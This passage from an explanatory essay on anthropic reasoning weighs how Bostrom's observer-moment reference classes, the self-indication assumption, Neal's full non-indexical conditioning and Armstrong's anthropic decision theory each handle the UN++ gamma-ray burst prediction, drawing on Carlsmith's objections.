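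In both of those cases the choice is connected to the result, because the two programs run the same computation and the predictor's forecast tracks what you do. An outside observer who watched many such cases could see the connection, but one who watched many people make commitments about boulders would see boulders swerve no more often than usual.

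## Which theories avoid the prediction, and at what cost?

Bostrom's own solution is to keep random sampling but replace observers with observer-moments, which are brief time-segments of an observer. In *Observation Selection Theory*, chapter 10 of *Anthropic Bias*, he argues that SSA ignores some of your indexical information, because it accounts for which observer you are but not for which part of that observer's life you are living through. Under his strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

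His simplest example is Mr Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. Mr Amnesiac spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. He can't remember how long he has been awake, though posters in both rooms explain the arrangement. SSA doesn't help him, because there is only one observer he could be. Under SSSA he should be two-thirds confident that he is in Room 1, because two-thirds of his observer-moments occur there.

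### A reference class that depends on what you know

Dividing people into observer-moments doesn't by itself remove the UN++ prediction, since the colonists would have vast numbers of observer-moments too. But it allows one person to belong to different reference classes at different times. Bostrom illustrates this with a new version of Incubator. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it creates only the black-bearded person. Everyone spends an hour in the dark, then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. For simplicity, each hour counts as one observer-moment.

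Suppose you see that you have a black beard. If all observer-moments are in one reference class, half of those in the tails world belong to someone who knows he has a black beard, compared with a quarter in the heads world. Your evidence is twice as probable on tails, so your confidence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3, by the same reasoning that produces the UN++ prediction.

Bostrom gets a different answer by using separate classes for people in the dark, people who know their beard is black, and people who know it is white. Everyone in the black-beard class sees a black beard whichever way the coin fell, so the evidence is equally probable on heads and tails, and your confidence in heads stays at 1/2.

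He names UN++ among the cases this resolves, though he doesn't work it through. The officials are wondering whether the bursts will happen, whereas any colonists would already know. If the officials' class leaves out the colonists, promising more colonists doesn't make the officials' position any less probable, so the penalty of m for each burst disappears. The probability of each burst stays at 90%, and the chance that none of the ten happens stays at one in ten billion.

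While you are still in the dark, you can work out that if your beard is black, the probability of heads is 1/3. An obvious objection is that you should therefore adopt that figure when the lights come on and you see a black beard. Bostrom replies that you have lost information as well as gained it. In the dark you knew that your present observer-moment was one of ignorance about your beard, and that is no longer true. Your new evidence isn't just your old evidence plus a fact about your beard, so the usual rule for updating doesn't require you to accept 1/3.

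This reply lets you predict that your confidence in heads will, on average, rise when the lights come on. In the dark, you think heads has a probability of 1/2 and that you have a one in four chance of a white beard. Once you see your beard, your confidence in heads will be 100% if it is white and 50% if it is black, which averages 62.5%. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* objects to a similar proposal on these grounds, because if you expect evidence to raise your confidence, your confidence should already be higher. Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's reply would also loosen the rules for updating beliefs in ordinary cases, since learning anything takes you from a moment when you didn't know it to one when you do.

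### Why the class can't be too narrow

The narrowest possible reference class contains only observer-moments that you couldn't tell apart from your own. This definition would also leave the chance of each burst at 90%. Bostrom rejects it because it brings back the problem of freak observers in a very large universe. If our class contains only people who make exactly our observations, then every theory that implies someone makes them predicts our evidence with certainty, and no measurement can decide between those theories.

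He gives a smaller example with three rooms. On one theory, two rooms hold people with black beards and one holds someone with a white beard, and on the other theory the numbers are reversed. If the theories start out equally probable and you have a black beard, you should be 2/3 confident in the theory with more black beards. A reference class containing everyone gives that answer, but the narrowest reference class leaves your confidence at 1/2.

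The right class must therefore include some people whose evidence differs from yours, but still separate the colonists from the officials. Bostrom doesn't identify a single class that does this. He suspects that the choice will always be partly subjective, and compares it to choosing a prior, where many Bayesians allow reasonable people to differ. Anyone willing to accept the UN++ prediction may keep the universal class. If the list has one burst and m is 1,000, two officials with the same evidence could thus be 90% and 0.9% confident of the burst without either being irrational.

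Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects the comparison between choosing a reference class and choosing a prior. He argues that the choice of reference class shouldn't affect what you expect to happen because, unlike a prior, it doesn't reflect any belief about the world.

### Red and blue jackets

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom draws the class to fit the answers he wants. By making the change of class optional, Bostrom in effect admits that nothing else supports it. Carlsmith also argues that it fails by Bostrom's own standards. He imagines that God tosses a fair coin to decide how many people to create and what colour jackets they wear. You find yourself in a red jacket. Your confidence in heads then depends on the reference class:

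| People created | One class for everyone | Separate class for people who know their jacket is red |
|---|---|---|
| Heads: one red. Tails: one red and a million blue | 99.9999% | 50% |
| Heads: a million red. Tails: one red and 999,999 blue | 99.9999% | 50% |

Bostrom wants 50% in the first row, which has the same structure as UN++. He needs 99.9999% in the second, where both outcomes have the same number of people, because he thinks science in a very large universe depends on such inferences. Neither reference class gives both answers. Carlsmith thinks it would be absurd to switch classes between the two cases, since they differ only in how many extra people have red jackets if the coin lands heads.

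Bostrom's chapter predates this objection by almost two decades but contains the beginnings of a reply. He suggests that people might share a class if they are applying the same rule to the problem. Someone who already knows the answer, as the colonists would, isn't really applying a rule to it. In the three-room example, people with white beards are still unsure which theory is true, so they can stay in the class and the answer is 2/3.

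But this suggestion doesn't help with Carlsmith's equal-number case. Anyone in a blue jacket there knows that the coin fell tails, so the reference class would leave them out, and your confidence in heads would be 50%. Now suppose that one of the million people created on heads gets a blue jacket instead of a red one. People in blue jackets can no longer tell how the coin fell, so everyone shares a class again, and your confidence in heads rises to 99.9999%. Changing one person's jacket shouldn't make that much difference. Carlsmith allows that an equal-number version of "Save the puppy", his case of a boulder that swerves, may be harder to build, and the same may be true of UN++.

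### Treating your existence as evidence

The self-indication assumption (SIA), on which your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply, removes the prediction without any change of reference class. Olum shows that this exactly cancels the penalty for being early. If a hypothesis implies T observers in all, its probability after you take account of both your existence and your birth rank is proportional to

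prior × T × 1/T = prior.

The factor of T comes from SIA and the factor of 1/T from SSA. With one burst and m = 1,000, the odds in favor of the burst start at 9 to 1. They rise to 9,000 to 1 when the officials take their own existence into account, because a burst would lead to a thousand times as many people. When the officials also take their early birth ranks into account, the odds return to 9 to 1, so the probability of the burst stays at 90%.

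Later versions of SIA count only observers who have the same evidence as you. Colonists would know that they weren't the officials, so they don't count. The officials then get 90% directly, with no probability shift to cancel.

The standard objection to SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. In it, physicists consider two theories of everything equally plausible. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more probable.

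Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories start out equally probable, but he suggests that they might not. Suppose a stranger offers you $10 tomorrow for $1 today, and you refuse. You would presumably still refuse if he offered $10 million, so your confidence in him must fall at least as fast as his promises grow. If we should treat cosmological theories the same way, a theory with a larger universe has a lower prior, which could cancel the advantage it gets from having more observers.

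Bostrom and Ćirković, who call SIA "a blind alley" in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reply that scientists prefer theories with fewer assumptions, not theories with less matter, and that cosmologists readily accept an enormous universe. They also change the story so that Olum's prior against larger universes makes no difference. Two new theories agree on the size of the universe, but one makes observers a trillion times more densely spread. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 on the denser universe, and loses when an experiment favors the other theory. The experiment had a one in a million chance of misleading them, which isn't enough to overcome SIA's trillion to one odds for the denser universe, so he makes the same bet again. Olum could give theories a lower prior for having more observers, whatever the size of the universe, but that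 would cancel SIA and bring back the doomsday argument.

Carlsmith finds the philosopher's verdict unattractive but thinks it unfair to imagine him losing, because he would almost always win if SIA is correct. SSA also leads to disputes with scientists. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* gives an example in which archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of people like us lived in prehistory. A philosopher who accepts SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, because it would be improbable for us to come after so many others.

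### Can SIA be exploited in the same way?

Carlsmith tests SIA with a version of the puppy case. You set up a machine that will make a trillion copies of you in sealed white rooms if the boulder swerves. You then enter such a room yourself either way. Under SIA, you have no reason to expect a swerve before you go in, but once you are inside you should be confident that the boulder swerved, because far more people would be in your situation if it had.

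UN++ could try something similar by promising to make a trillion copies of each official if none of the ten bursts happens. Suppose the original officials wait in sealed rooms until the danger has passed. Before going in, they should think each burst 90% likely, but once inside they should be about 99% confident that none happened, because a trillion copies outweigh the initial odds of ten billion to one against it.

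Carlsmith admits that this is awkward, because you can foresee becoming confident of something you now think is false. He still considers it less bad than the original problem. Under SIA, unlike under SSA, you don't expect the scheme to work when you set it up, so you have no reason to seek it out.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that only SIA can avoid results like the UN++ prediction. Your being early is evidence against a large future population, and nothing offsets that evidence unless a larger population makes your existence more probable, as it does under SIA. Suppose a machine will give humanity an unimaginably large future population unless the next hundred hands in a poker game are all royal flushes. The paper argues that anyone who rejects SIA must then expect a hundred royal flushes.

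The paper also argues against leaving future people out of the reference class. In its example, Adam doesn't yet know who he is or what year it is. He thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that the total population will reach ten billion. A voice then tells him that he is the first human. He was certain to be the first human if there were no descendants, but had only a one in ten billion chance of it if the population reached ten billion. He should therefore conclude that he will almost certainly have no descendants. He couldn't have excluded later people from his reference class before hearing the voice, because for all he knew he was one of them.

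The example shows why a fixed class of early people won't work. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, who would say that Adam changes class when he hears the voice, just as the bearded observer does when the lights come on.

Another objection to SIA is that it strongly supports an infinite universe, and even the view that every possible person exists. The paper accepts this and notes that some people already believe it for other reasons, such as David Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real. Carlsmith prefers SIA overall but is more troubled. He thinks it makes you certain that there are infinitely many people in your situation, then gives you no clear way to compare one infinite universe with another. Anyone who found it odd to learn about gamma-ray bursts from a birth rank may find this at least as hard to accept.

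### Doing without the sampling rule

Neal reaches much the same answers as SIA without assuming it. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning, you take account of everything you know, including every detail of your memories, except the indexical fact that the memories are yours. Your evidence is then that someone with exactly these memories exists.

He illustrates this with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely. Every subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. You know that someone got this sequence and that this person has your hair colour, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding. Each subject is extremely unlikely to match all of this, so the chance that someone does is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. You should therefore think 20 subjects twenty times as likely as one. SIA and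 SSA together give the same result, but here it follows from ordinary updating, without a reference class.

In UN++, whether a burst happens next year doesn't affect the chance that someone with an official's memories exists today. Creating more colonists doesn't affect it either, because they would have different memories. The probability of each burst therefore stays at 90%.

The method works well only if the universe is small enough that nobody else is likely to have exactly your memories. In a large enough universe, someone would have them whichever theory was true, and the evidence would stop favouring one theory over another, as it does with Bostrom's narrowest reference class. Neal mostly sets such universes aside. He accepts the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning when the theories differ in how densely observers are spread, which is the version Bostrom and Ćirković thought Olum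 couldn't escape. When the theories differ in the size of the universe, he thinks the example supports no clear conclusion.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids anthropic probabilities. His agents use the probabilities that an outsider would give to each possible world and choose whatever best serves their values, taking into account that others like them will choose the same way. Suppose a fair coin toss creates one person on heads and two identical people on tails, and each can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. People who want the largest total gain should pay up to about 67p, because two coupons win on tails. People who want the highest average gain should pay only up to 50p. The two groups bet as if they accepted SIA and SSA respectively, though both give heads and tails equal probability.

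Armstrong's paper leaves UN++ for later work, but the post *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* describes it, along with other paradoxes, as feeling "a lot less counter-intuitive" on this approach. Extending the coupon example shows why. With one burst and an m of 1,000, an extra £1 for one person raises the average by a thousandth as much if the burst happens as it does otherwise. Officials who care about the average would therefore bet as if the burst had a 0.9% chance, as SSA implies, while those who care about the total would bet as if it had a 90% chance. The 0.9% would reflect what the officials value rather than how likely they think the burst is.

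Officials may still want to know what to expect, but Armstrong's theory, by design, gives no anthropic probability. Carlsmith makes a similar point about approaches of this kind. People with different values can all ask whether the doomsday argument is sound, and it would be odd if the answer depended on whether they cared about totals or averages.

### Accepting the prediction

One can also keep SSA and believe that the bursts won't happen. Bostrom describes Leslie as "quite willing to bite the bullets", which seems to conflict with Leslie's view that Eve shouldn't dismiss the risk of pregnancy. The two positions are consistent if Leslie accepts such predictions only when the relevant part of the future is already as good as settled.

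In UN++, this would make the prediction depend on the state of the stars. Leslie could go on expecting the bursts if nothing has yet determined whether they will happen, but he would have to expect all ten forecasts to fail if the radiation is already on its way.

Carlsmith rejects SSA, but he thinks that anyone who accepts it should use the class of all observer-moments and accept the results, because that is less arbitrary than choosing an intermediate class. He adds that this would also favour solipsism, the view that you are the only person who exists. If more than 100 billion people have lived, SSA multiplies the odds on solipsism by more than 100 billion. An official who accepted this would need to start out extraordinarily sure that her colleagues were real to have any reason to worry about the bursts.
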